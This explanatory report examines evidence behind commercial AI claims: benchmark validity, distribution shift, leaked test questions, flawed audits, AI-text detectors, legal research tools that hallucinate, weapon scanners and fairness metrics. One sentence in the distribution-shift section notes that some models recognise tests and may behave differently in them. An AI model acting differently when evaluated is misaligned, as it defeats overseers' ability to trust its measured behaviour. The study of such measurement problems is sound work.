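A score can be correct, and come from a large enough test, without measuring the property in the claim. This is a failure of construct validity. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) give an example in *Auditing the Audit*. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, on 200 questions from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark for social bias. Changing the demographic group in a question made no measurable difference to the model's score. A fair model should behave this way, so a seller could present the result as evidence of fairness.

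The model answered only 34 percent of the three-option questions correctly. Guessing would produce about the same score, and a model that guesses treats every group alike. The measured difference of zero between groups was accurate, but it supports a claim of fairness only if the model can also do the task.

Hospital summaries raise the same problem. One easy way to score a summary is to count how many of its words also appear in a doctor's version. A summary that drops the "not" from "not allergic to penicillin" would score almost the same. To check whether word overlap is a good stand-in for safety, the seller could have doctors grade a few hundred summaries and compare the grades with the overlap scores. Employers can check a hiring test in a similar way, by seeing whether people with high scores later do the job well.

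### Different questions in use

Even when a test measures the right thing, distribution shift (a difference between the cases tested and the cases met in use) can leave a claim unsupported. Badhe and colleagues describe language models that do well on standardised bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes and the procedural rules of lower courts. The exam score accurately reflects performance on the exam, but it doesn't support the claim that the model is reliable for a lawyer who works mostly in a county court.

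Suppose a legal tool gets 95 percent of common questions right and 60 percent of questions about local rules. On a test set with nine common questions for every local one, it scores 91.5 percent. A firm that asks equal numbers of each will get 77.5 percent, even though the tool's accuracy on each type is the same. If the seller publishes the two figures separately, the firm can calculate the average for its own mix of questions.

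The way users write can also shift. The review cites evidence that models fail on reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve reliably in standard English. It also cites work finding that models did worse on messages in Indian languages when these were written in Roman letters, as is common online, than when they were written in the languages' own scripts. The review dates from February 2026, so newer models may do better, but a seller can't find out by testing only on tidy standard text.

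A tester who knows how the use will differ from the test can adjust the statistics by giving more weight to under-represented cases. Li, Hays and colleagues extend their guarantee to known shifts of this kind. Reweighting cannot help with a type of question that the test left out altogether. Some models also recognise tests and may behave differently in them.

### Leaked questions and selected scores

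A test question has leaked if the model's training data contained it. The model may then recall the answer without being able to work it out. If a model can solve 70 percent of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, it will score about 76 percent.

*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) looks for signs that models have already seen the material they are tested on. It examines SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models repair real bugs in public software. The researchers gave models only the written description of a bug and asked which file contained it. The best model named the right file 76 percent of the time, but no model exceeded 53 percent on software projects outside the benchmark. Some of the gap could be because the other projects are harder or less well known. Still, a model that can often name the right file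 without seeing a project's code probably encountered the project in training.

Testers can reduce the problem by writing new questions after the model's training has finished, or by keeping questions secret. But outsiders can't inspect secret questions for mistakes.

Selective reporting inflates scores even when no test questions have leaked. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 model versions on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. It is sensible to try many versions and release the best, but advertising the winner's score is a mistake because that version was probably lucky as well as good. If 27 equally good models with a true accuracy of 80 percent each answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the top score would be about 82.5 percent on average. Retesting the winner on new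 questions would remove the excess.

Sellers can also choose among ways of scoring the same answers. In an experiment on one small model, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from the model's text. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent with identical model output. The lower figure came from a faulty setup, so the higher one may well be fairer. But a buyer comparing two products with scores of 50 and 55 percent can't tell whether the difference comes from the models or the scoring.

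Fixing the method in advance helps but still leaves room for judgment. The audit of compression claims had a registered protocol, yet its count of undersized tests went from one to five, then four, then back to one as its author reinterpreted the rule about margins and excluded a claim. The paper discloses more than most sellers do by reporting each of these changes.

### When the audit is wrong

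One common way to check a benchmark is to edit its questions. Some edits, such as a new layout, should not affect the answers, while others should change them. If a model's score changes only when it should, that is some evidence that the benchmark measures what people say it does.

Li, Fan and Zhuang ran checks of this kind on five safety benchmarks, and then looked for mistakes in their own work. They found five kinds of failure that a reader could not have detected from the reported numbers:

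- Edits that never reached the model. The scoring code built its own copy of each question, so on two benchmarks a change of answer labels had no effect at all. This makes a model look more stable than it is.
- Software that misread answers. On one benchmark it could interpret only 44 percent of a model's answers, and it marked the rest wrong.
- Scoring that departed from the benchmark's design. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the code counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct choice. A score of 99 percent looked like excellent fairness but meant that the model almost always preferred the stereotype.
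- Margins of error that ignored the link between each original question and its edited versions.
- One summary ratio for benchmarks that need opposite readings. On BBQ, where a fair model should not react to a change of group, the ratio penalised models for behaving well.

One of the scoring errors appeared while the researchers were fixing an earlier fault. They noticed it only when they inspected the probabilities behind individual answers.

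The study covers only two open models, with about 7 billion parameters each, on 200 questions per benchmark, using one random seed and one prompt format. It shows that these mistakes can happen and can produce believable numbers, but it cannot show how often professional auditors make them. The evidence for the fault in the margins of error is weaker than the rest because it comes from a third model outside the main comparison.

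The paper also does not show that any of the five benchmarks is bad. None of its ten combinations of model and benchmark passed the researchers' six-point checklist, but none could have, because the researchers had not fully implemented two of the checks. They propose that auditors publish a log of every error they found, including how much it changed the results. This would take an auditor little effort, and a buyer could ask for the log without knowing any statistics.

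### Claims that tests support well

A single test can show that something is possible or refute an absolute claim such as "hallucination-free". Tests can also support limits on how often something happens, provided the claim names the version, the period and the population. Pieces could have advertised, for example: "In a random sample of 3,000 summaries from four Texas hospitals in March 2024, two doctors checking each summary found no severe errors." By the rule of three, this supports a rate of detectable severe errors below 1 in 1,000, with 95 percent confidence, for that version of the software at those hospitals. This limit is a hundred times higher than the figure Pieces used, but a hospital in Houston could judge whether its own patients resemble the sample and repeat the check.

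A test can also support a comparison made on the same terms, such as "On 10,000 questions drawn from our customers' requests in October, the new version's accuracy was within one point of the old version's, the margin we set beforehand." The seller has to repeat the test when the model or the customers' requests change. For the hospital claim, checking another 3,000 summaries at five minutes each would take each doctor 250 hours, which a software company could reasonably pay for with every major update.

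## Claims that a product is accurate

Accuracy claims are the easiest assurance claims to check, because anyone who has enough cases with known answers can count the errors. Most disputes about accuracy claims are over which cases to include and what counts as an error.

### Workado's 98 percent

From at least November 2022 until June 2024, Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could distinguish human writing from AI writing with 98 percent accuracy, or 98.3 percent in some places. It said the detector could recognise text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard, and had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. For part of that period, Workado charged $49 a month for unlimited use.

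According to the FTC's complaint, Workado had not built the model behind the detector or tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. The model came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share their work. Nicolai Sivesind and Andreas Winje, students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, had made it for a bachelor's thesis on spotting machine-written academic text. They trained it on 20,000 research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and tested it on abstracts that were not in the training data. It labelled 98.2 percent of them correctly.

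The students also tested the model on non-academic text and published the results. Workado could therefore have looked up the figures that the FTC later used against it.

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy that Workado advertised for all text |
| 98.2% | Accuracy on research abstracts |
| 74.5% | Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model caught |

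The accuracy of Workado's detector fell from 98 percent because of distribution shift. The text changed from academic writing to marketing copy, and Workado also promoted the detector for text from GPT-4, Claude and Bard, none of which had contributed to the training data.

In the FTC's complaint, 53.2 percent is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it correctly identified, so it doesn't measure how the detector treats human writing. People often misread it as overall accuracy. The FTC's press release called it the "accuracy rate on general-purpose content", and an FTC official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the 74.5 and 53.2 percent come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector must have labelled about 96 percent of the human texts correctly, whereas a coin toss would get about half of them right.

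On those assumptions, about 93 percent of the texts the detector flagged on such a test would be machine-written, but so would a third of the texts it passed. Workado sold the detector partly to marketers who wanted to know whether other people would recognise their copy as AI-written. The complaint compares the detector to a coin toss for these customers, and the comparison is fair because someone who submits only AI-written text learns very little from a tool that misses nearly half of it.

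The students had shared another model, trained on a mixture of abstracts and Wikipedia introductions, which did almost perfectly on Wikipedia text. It might have suited Workado's customers better, although encyclopedia entries also differ from marketing copy. Workado's advertising also made it unclear what "accurate" meant. One passage boasted that the detector was so good that "it will even flag human-written text as AI if it sounds robotic", although every such flag is an error by the measure behind the 98 percent figure.

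The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, imposes the evidence rules described earlier and requires Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement and tell them that the FTC believes the company lacked proof for the 98 percent claim. The order lasts 20 years and includes no fine or refund, but each later violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The agency declined because it considered the duty to hold evidence sufficient. It also turned down a request that Workado publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) had described a duty to post a summary of the evidence within a day of making a claim, but the final order does not include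 it. The FTC can inspect Workado's evidence, but the order does not give a school or a marketing firm the right to see it.

### Commercial detectors in 2026

Workado's detector was a student project, so its results aren't evidence against the companies that specialise in detection. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame tested two of the leading commercial products, Pangram and GPTZero, in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026).

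The researchers collected 642 published English abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots could have written them, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. The researchers then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce three new versions of each abstract: a rewrite based on the abstract alone, a rewrite with the full article as context, and a new abstract based on the article alone. Each detector scores a text from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.5 or more as a flag.

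| Share flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 14.9% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Rewritten from the abstract alone | 64.4% | 80.1% | 37.6% | 48.5% |
| Rewritten with the article as context | 80.1% | 82.1% | 45.4% | 51.2% |
| Written from the article alone | 97.4% | 97.3% | 84.3% | 85.1% |

Karr and colleagues report that Pangram advertises a near-zero false positive rate for text it labels fully AI-generated, and that GPTZero claims a rate of 0.08 percent on its own benchmark. Neither detector flagged any of 306 human-written abstracts, which is consistent with both claims. But by the rule of three, this result only shows, with 95 percent confidence, that each detector's false positive rate is below about 1 percent. A detector with a true rate of 0.5 percent, six times GPTZero's figure, would have had about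 a one in five chance of flagging none of the 306 abstracts. To support a rate below 0.08 percent, a detector would have to flag none of about 3,700 human-written texts.

The difference between a false positive rate of 1 percent and one of 0.08 percent matters to anyone who gets flagged. Suppose one text in ten is machine-written and a detector catches 97 percent of those. About one flag in 12 would be wrong at the 1 percent rate, compared with about one in 136 at 0.08 percent. The vendors may also have trained their products on old published abstracts, which would make such abstracts easier to classify than a student's unpublished essay.

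The results for fully machine-written abstracts are less flattering. GPTZero claims, based on its benchmark, that it catches 99.6 percent of AI text. At that rate it would have missed about three of the 642 abstracts that Gemini wrote from the articles, but it missed almost 100. Pangram claims 99.98 percent accuracy on AI-generated text, so it should probably have missed none, but it missed 17. These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. The vendors may well have reported their benchmark results correctly, but those results did not hold for scientific abstracts written by Gemini. Pangram still caught 97 percent, which is impressive, and a school that only wants to catch unedited chatbot text could find it useful.

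Both products also did much better than a general chatbot given the same job. GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model used as a rough baseline, flagged 47 percent of the abstracts from 2013 to 2015 as AI-written. A teacher who pastes an essay into a chatbot and asks whether AI wrote it could get a similarly bad answer.

The flags on recent originals are hard to interpret because nobody recorded which authors had used AI. Karr and colleagues acknowledge this, and call the 14.9 and 8.9 percent "flag rates" rather than false positive rates. But in an appendix they call these rates inconsistent with the vendors' claims, which would be true only if many of the flagged authors had written unaided.

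Flag rates also varied widely by subject. Pangram flagged 27 percent of recent theology abstracts and 24 percent of those in political science, compared with 10 percent in computer science and 2 percent in chemistry. The researchers found that texts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher scores, and they warn of a higher risk for writers outside the sciences. But neither detector flagged any of the 152 theology and political science abstracts from 2013 to 2015, when scholars in those fields also used long words, so greater use of AI is a simpler explanation for the change. It would be a little surprising if theologians used AI more than computer scientists do, but part of the gap may arise because Pangram detects AI text better in theology. When Gemini rewrote recent abstracts from the abstract alone, Pangram flagged 92 percent of those in theology and 70 percent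 of those in computer science.

### Whether a flag on edited text is an error

Pangram flagged 64 to 80 percent of "light" AI edits, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 percent. This is likely to be the most quoted result. Karr and colleagues describe these edits as a stand-in for the AI help that many universities allow, and conclude that using detectors punishes honest students.

This result doesn't show many false positives. Gemini's instructions were to rewrite the abstract so that it would "sound better and more human-like", and to make at least some changes. The model chose much of the wording, so a detector that flags the rewrite has found what its vendor says it finds. Under this reading, Pangram's mistakes are the 20 to 36 percent of rewrites that it missed.

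Pangram also advertises four labels, from fully human through light and moderate assistance to fully AI-generated, and GPTZero has a category for mixed text. Pangram would arguably be right to label a rewritten abstract "lightly assisted" but wrong to label it "fully AI-generated". The study used a single score for each text and did not report the labels, so it can't show whether Pangram labelled the abstracts correctly, and it doesn't test Pangram's claim of near-zero false positives on the "fully AI-generated" label.

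Whether a detector is right to flag a student's AI-rewritten essay depends on the university's rules. If the university bans all generative AI, the flag is correct. If it allows students to polish their own work with AI, the same flag may lead it to accuse someone who did nothing wrong. The detector can't distinguish these cases because the text doesn't show whose ideas it contains or what the rules are. Karr and colleagues make essentially this argument, which holds even if the detector never misidentifies AI wording. They recommend that universities review drafts and revision histories, ask students to explain their work, and treat a detector's score as weak evidence at most.

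The detectors were also easy to defeat. The researchers ran the abstracts through Undetectable AI, one of several "humanizers" that rewrite text to evade detection. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 4 percent or less of the AI versions. Undetectable AI promises a refund if a detector flags its output as not human, and these results suggest it would seldom have to pay. However, the researchers didn't check whether the humanized abstracts kept their meaning, and the texts grew from 180 words to 229 on average, so a student who used the tool might escape detection but hand in worse work.

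Karr and colleagues conclude that an honest student who uses AI for editing runs a greater risk than a cheat who uses a humanizer. This is correct if the risk is that of being flagged and the policy permits editing. In an appendix, they warn against treating the two figures as entries in one table of errors, because they count the rewritten text as the author's own for one figure and as the machine's for the other.

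The study covers published abstracts, not student essays, and doesn't test writing by people using a second language. It used one model for the rewriting, one humanizer and one version of each detector. Changing the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 or 0.6 made little difference on the recent abstracts, so the choice of cut-off doesn't explain the results. The researchers thank Pangram for the use of its software, though the paper doesn't read as promotion for the company.

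### "Hallucination-free" legal research

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate legal research in the United States. Both sell AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for documents relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then work from the text of a case instead of relying on what it learned in training.

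LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before running the test, so that they could not later drop the ones the tools answered well.

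Eighty of the questions were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on a particular court or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for someone's solar panels.

The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what the answer said. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. They graded the answers by hand. Another grader, who independently marked a sample of 48, agreed with them 85 percent of the time, so some of the verdicts are debatable.

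LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI, another Thomson Reuters product, also hallucinated on about 17 percent, but it gave incomplete answers to 62 percent. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated more than 40 percent of the time, about the same as Westlaw, while Lexis+ AI did so about 20 percent of the time. All three tools hallucinated less often overall than GPT-4, the general-purpose model the researchers used for comparison.

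With 202 questions, each hallucination rate has a margin of error of about five to seven percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether these questions resemble what lawyers ask. Magesh and colleagues chose many of them to probe known weaknesses of language models, but these trick questions did not inflate the rates. The tools were most accurate on questions with false premises and did worse on the types that lawyers ask most.

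The comparison also depends on whether errors are counted per answer or per sentence. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. Westlaw may therefore have been closer to Lexis+ AI in errors per sentence than in errors per answer. A lawyer still has to check the whole answer, so longer answers take longer to check even if each sentence is equally reliable.

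### How a citation can be real and the answer wrong

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool cited a real case from the Eastern District of Virginia, so the citation was "hallucination-free" in the sense that it wasn't made up. But a different judge wrote the opinion, and almost no one has cited it since.

In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state land as if it were in force. It cited *Byrd v. State*, also a real case, in which Missouri's supreme court struck the law down.

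Both links led to genuine documents, so LexisNexis could say that its claim about linked citations was true, and it defends the claim on that basis. Its product chief, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext, a legal technology site, that "linked" means a user can open and review the reference, and that a missing link warns the user that the company could not validate the citation. This useful feature addresses the problem of citations to nonexistent cases, which had embarrassed lawyers who used ChatGPT.

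Few buyers would read "hallucination-free" so narrowly. Magesh and colleagues point out that, on this reading, a tool that answered every question with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would have a perfect record. Errors like the one about *Byrd* are also harder to catch than invented cases. A quick search shows that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read *Byrd* to learn that it says the opposite of the answer.

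The Thomson Reuters claim has a similar explanation. LawNext quotes the full interview, in which the executive, Mike Dahn, went on to say that the company did not often see "a made-up case name or a made-up statute". If that is all he meant by hallucination, the Stanford results don't refute him. But the company also made broader claims, including that its safeguards ensure answers "are grounded in good law", and these are hard to reconcile with a hallucination rate of one in three.

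### The dispute over which product was tested

In the study's first version, from May 2024, the researchers tested only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of how-to guides, not court decisions. Thomson Reuters objected that the tool was not intended for primary legal research, and LawNext's Bob Ambrogi agreed that comparing it with Lexis+ AI was unfair. Greg Lambert, of the law firm Jackson Walker, gave the Westlaw product one of the questions that the study had reported as a failure, and it answered correctly.

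The criticism was sound, but Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that they had asked three times for access to the Westlaw product without getting it. Thomson Reuters then provided access, and in the new test the company's preferred product hallucinated about twice as often as the one it had called unsuitable. The preferred product also gave accurate answers about twice as often, because it attempted far more questions.

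LexisNexis complained that the researchers had never contacted it and had defined hallucination too broadly. It said that its own analysis showed a much lower rate, and that an upgrade released in late April 2024, after the test, had fixed many of the problems. Thomson Reuters also said that its internal tests showed a lower rate. Both companies could be right, particularly if they counted only invented cases as hallucinations, but an outsider can't judge an internal rate without seeing the questions and the grading.

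The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, and language models have improved enormously since. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in an online law and technology journal, points out that the study covers neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. The study's error rates of 17 and 33 percent are too old to quote for a product on sale in late 2026.

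This type of error still occurs, though. In April 2026 a federal appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, criticised a lawyer whose brief had been prepared with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading legal arguments. The court blamed the lawyer for leaving the checking to staff. One brief can't show how often the tool goes wrong, but it does show that an answer can cite real cases and still be unreliable.

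LexisNexis narrowed its claim with its second-generation product in 2024, promising "not perfection" but linked citations free of hallucinations. That is more honest, although a buyer still needs to know what the company means by "hallucinations". A law firm could find out more by testing the current version on 100 research questions the firm has already answered. If the tool got 17 wrong, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a tool that errs on one question in six from one that errs on one in fifty. The firm's own questions would be better than the Stanford ones, because those are public and a developer may have tuned its product on them.

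Magesh and colleagues thought that, even at the 2024 error rates, the tools could help considerably as a first step in research, provided that lawyers checked the results. A tool that finds the right case in seconds can save time even if its summary is sometimes wrong. But this use becomes less safe the more a seller persuades lawyers that checking is unnecessary.

### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv sells Express, a walk-through security scanner that uses AI to distinguish weapons from harmless belongings. When the FTC sued Evolv in November 2024, stadiums, hospitals and more than 800 schools in 40 states had the scanners. According to the FTC, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items, without people having to empty their pockets or bags. Evolv allegedly also promised labour savings of 70 percent compared with metal detectors and, as DataGuidance reports,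 screening ten times as fast.

The FTC alleged that the scanners had missed weapons in several schools while sounding alarms for laptops, binders and water bottles. In October 2022 one of them missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the scanner's sensitivity in response, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 percent. If this means half the students set off an alarm, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 every morning.

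A more sensitive setting catches more knives but also flags more binders, so an operator can't have the best detection rate and the best false alarm rate at the same time. This trade-off undermines the claim more than the missed knife does. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting for finding knives. It told customers that the scanners would still miss some knives and sound more false alarms, and that schools might need extra staff. It also advised them to add conveyor belts to divert harmless items. The FTC noted that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors Evolv had promised to improve on. In a passage of the complaint quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the FTC also called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because Express detects only metal.

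Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. According to PYMNTS's *FTC: Evolv Oversold Abilities of AI-Powered Weapon Detector*, the company pointed out that the FTC had not challenged the technology's fundamental effectiveness. This has some merit, since a scanner can be useful without finding every weapon. A federal court approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed or labour costs without reliable evidence.

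It also let some schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Schools could not cancel if they had first tried the scanners for at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more, or had ordered extra scanners after more than 45 days of use. The FTC presumably thought these schools had seen enough of the product to judge it themselves. That is reasonable for false alarms, which staff see every day, but staff learn very little about missed weapons from a month's use.

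### The New York subway pilot

New York City tried Evolv's scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days in the summer of 2024. Mayor Eric Adams had promoted them as a way to find guns. The police counted 2,749 scans, 118 false positives, 12 knives and no guns, as CBS News also reported. They published these results in October, in a four-sentence statement, after repeated requests from City & State (2024), a local politics magazine.

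If each knife set off one alarm, there were 130 alarms, and the precision was

12 ÷ (12 + 118) = 9.2 percent

Roughly ten out of every eleven people the scanner flagged had no weapon. With so few alarms, the true share who had one could be from about 5 to 15 percent. Even these figures may overstate the scanner's accuracy, because the police gave few details about the knives, and many people carry small knives for work.

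The police reported a false positive rate of 4.29 percent, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. They divided the false alarms by all scans, including those of people with knives. Dividing by only the scans of people without a weapon gives 4.31 percent, assuming that the scanners missed no weapons, so the difference is negligible. Precision was poor mainly because fewer than one scan in 200 turned up a knife, even though the false positive rate sounds low and 95 percent of scans passed without an alarm. For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have had to be about a tenth of what it was.

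The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure". The counts contradict any claim that the scanners ignore harmless items, but they don't show whether the scanners can find guns, because nobody knows whether any of the people scanned were carrying one. By the rule of three, finding no guns in 2,749 scans is consistent with as many as one detectable gun per 900 people. People carrying guns may also have avoided the scanners, and the police didn't say how many riders refused a search. They also didn't say how long each scan took or how many officers it needed, so the pilot's results can't be used to test Evolv's claims about speed and labour.

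Many customers have stayed with Evolv. NYU Tandon's *Schools stick with Evolv after FTC action* describes high satisfaction among schools and venues, including Disney and NFL stadiums, and reports of weapons found. It also quotes Rachel Greenstadt, a professor at the university, who says the gains are real but there is "a big gap between the promises and the reality". A stadium that used to make every fan empty their pockets may be happy with a 4 percent false alarm rate. But customer satisfaction is poor evidence that a scanner finds all weapons, since a missed knife usually goes unnoticed.

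A school that lacks the scanner's miss rate can measure it by sending staff through with hidden test items. If the scanner detected a particular kind of knife on all 300 passes, with the position and bag varied, this would support a miss rate below about 1 percent for that kind of knife at that setting. The school would also need to count false alarms on ordinary mornings at the same setting, because a scanner that sounded for everybody would pass the first test too.

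## Claims that a product is unbiased

People can agree on an AI product's test results and still disagree about whether it is biased. This happened with COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict which defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) examined the data and found that both claims were correct.

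### Four meanings of "unbiased"

The word has at least four meanings that a tester can measure. For a tool that screens job applicants, they are:

- equal selection rates: the tool passes the same share of each group
- equal error rates: it wrongly rejects the same share of suitable applicants in each group, and wrongly passes the same share of unsuitable ones
- equal precision: the applicants it passes are equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to
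- equal treatment of matched individuals: two applicants who differ only in race or sex get the same result.

A hiring tool can give a man and a woman with identical résumés the same score and still select men and women at very different rates. This can happen if it scores applicants by years of experience and the women who apply have less experience on average. Adding points to every woman's score could equalise the selection rates, but a man and a woman with identical résumés would then get different scores.

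### Why the meanings conflict

The group measures also conflict with one another. Chouldechova shows that they are tied together by a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group's applicants who are suitable, and PPV is precision. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of unsuitable applicants the tool passes, and FNR is the false negative rate, the share of suitable applicants it rejects.

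The formula follows from counting. A share p of the group is suitable, and the tool passes a fraction 1 − FNR of them. For each suitable applicant it passes, it also passes (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. The false positive rate is the share of the group that is unsuitable but passed, divided by the total unsuitable share, 1 − p.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. Half of group A and a fifth of group B are suitable, and the tool has the same precision and the same false negative rate for both.

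| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants passed | 400 | 160 |
| Unsuitable applicants passed | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The seller could truthfully say that the tool misses the same share of good applicants in both groups and that its recommendations are equally reliable for both. A critic could also truthfully say that unsuitable applicants from group A are four times as likely to be selected as those from group B, or that group B's selection rate is two-fifths of group A's.

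Adjusting the tool to equalize one measure leaves another unequal. Raising group B's false positive rate to 20 percent would mean passing 160 of that group's unsuitable applicants instead of 40, which would lower precision for the group to 50 percent. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) shows that the tool can have equal selection rates and equal precision only if the share of suitable applicants it finds in each group is inversely proportional to the group's base rate. If it passed 200 people from each group at 80 percent precision, it would miss 20 percent of the suitable applicants in group B and 68 percent of those in group A.

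In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, that difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended.

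### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They require scores to match actual rates in each group, so that about 30 percent of people who score 30 percent have the predicted outcome. They also require people with the same outcome to get the same average score in both groups. A score can meet both conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or it predicts perfectly. Chouldechova's formula allows one more exception, a tool that never passes an unsuitable applicant. Such a tool has a false positive rate of zero and precision of 100 percent in every group, and it can still reject the same share of suitable applicants in each.

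The conflict shrinks as the base rates get closer. With base rates of 50 and 48 percent, the false positive rates in the example would be 20 and 18.5 percent, and few people would call that biased. The proofs apply to any way of making the decision, so an employer would still face the conflict after going back to human screeners.

The proofs also take the base rates as given, but critics can reasonably dispute those rates. Recidivism in this research usually means a new arrest. If the police arrest one group more often for the same behaviour, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing. Similarly, if managers underrate women, a hiring tool that predicts managers' ratings can have equal precision for men and women when measured against those ratings, while rejecting women who would have done the job well.

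The most important measure depends on the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for decisions about detention, where a false positive means holding someone who would not have offended. Suitable job applicants would presumably care most about false negatives, but employers rarely know enough about the people they reject to calculate error rates. Selection rates don't require this information, so they are much easier for an auditor to use.

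*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of fairness measures can certify a model as fair. As long as the two groups' data differ in any way, a model that passes every test on the list will fail some other test. This standard of fairness is very strict, since even a harmless difference, such as one group applying earlier in the day, counts as a failure. The theorem is a good reason to distrust "bias-free" as an absolute claim, but it doesn't make specific measures useless. The paper also shows that passing a longer, well-chosen list limits how unfair a model can still be.

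### IntelliVision's "zero bias"

IntelliVision sold face recognition software to manufacturers and other large customers. Its parent company used the software in home security products that let people gain access by scanning their faces. According to the FTC's complaint, the company promised on its website "Zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces". It made such claims from late 2018 to early 2024.

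The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, tests face recognition algorithms and publishes the results. It has found that many produce more false matches for African, East Asian and American Indian faces than for Eastern European ones, and more for women than for men. A home security system could let a stranger in because of a false match or keep the owner out because of a false non-match.

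IntelliVision submitted algorithms to NIST in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and the FTC alleged that their error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The complaint doesn't give the size of the differences, but any real difference contradicts a claim of "zero" bias.

IntelliVision also claimed one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. As of 19 December 2023, its algorithms were outside NIST's top 100 for false non-matches. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* points out that the company ranked 74th and 95th in two categories of a different NIST test, in which the software searches a database for a face. Those ranks are better but still not near the top.

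The "millions of faces" were allegedly images of about 100,000 people, plus variants the company generated from those images. Variants can help software cope with changes in lighting or angle, but they don't add people. Even a training set of millions would not have supported the claim of zero bias. It might explain why the software treated groups equally, but showing that it did would require testing the software on each group.

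The FTC also challenged a claim that no photo or video could fool the system. It alleged that IntelliVision's testing was too weak to support this and that the company had not checked whether the protection worked equally well for different groups.

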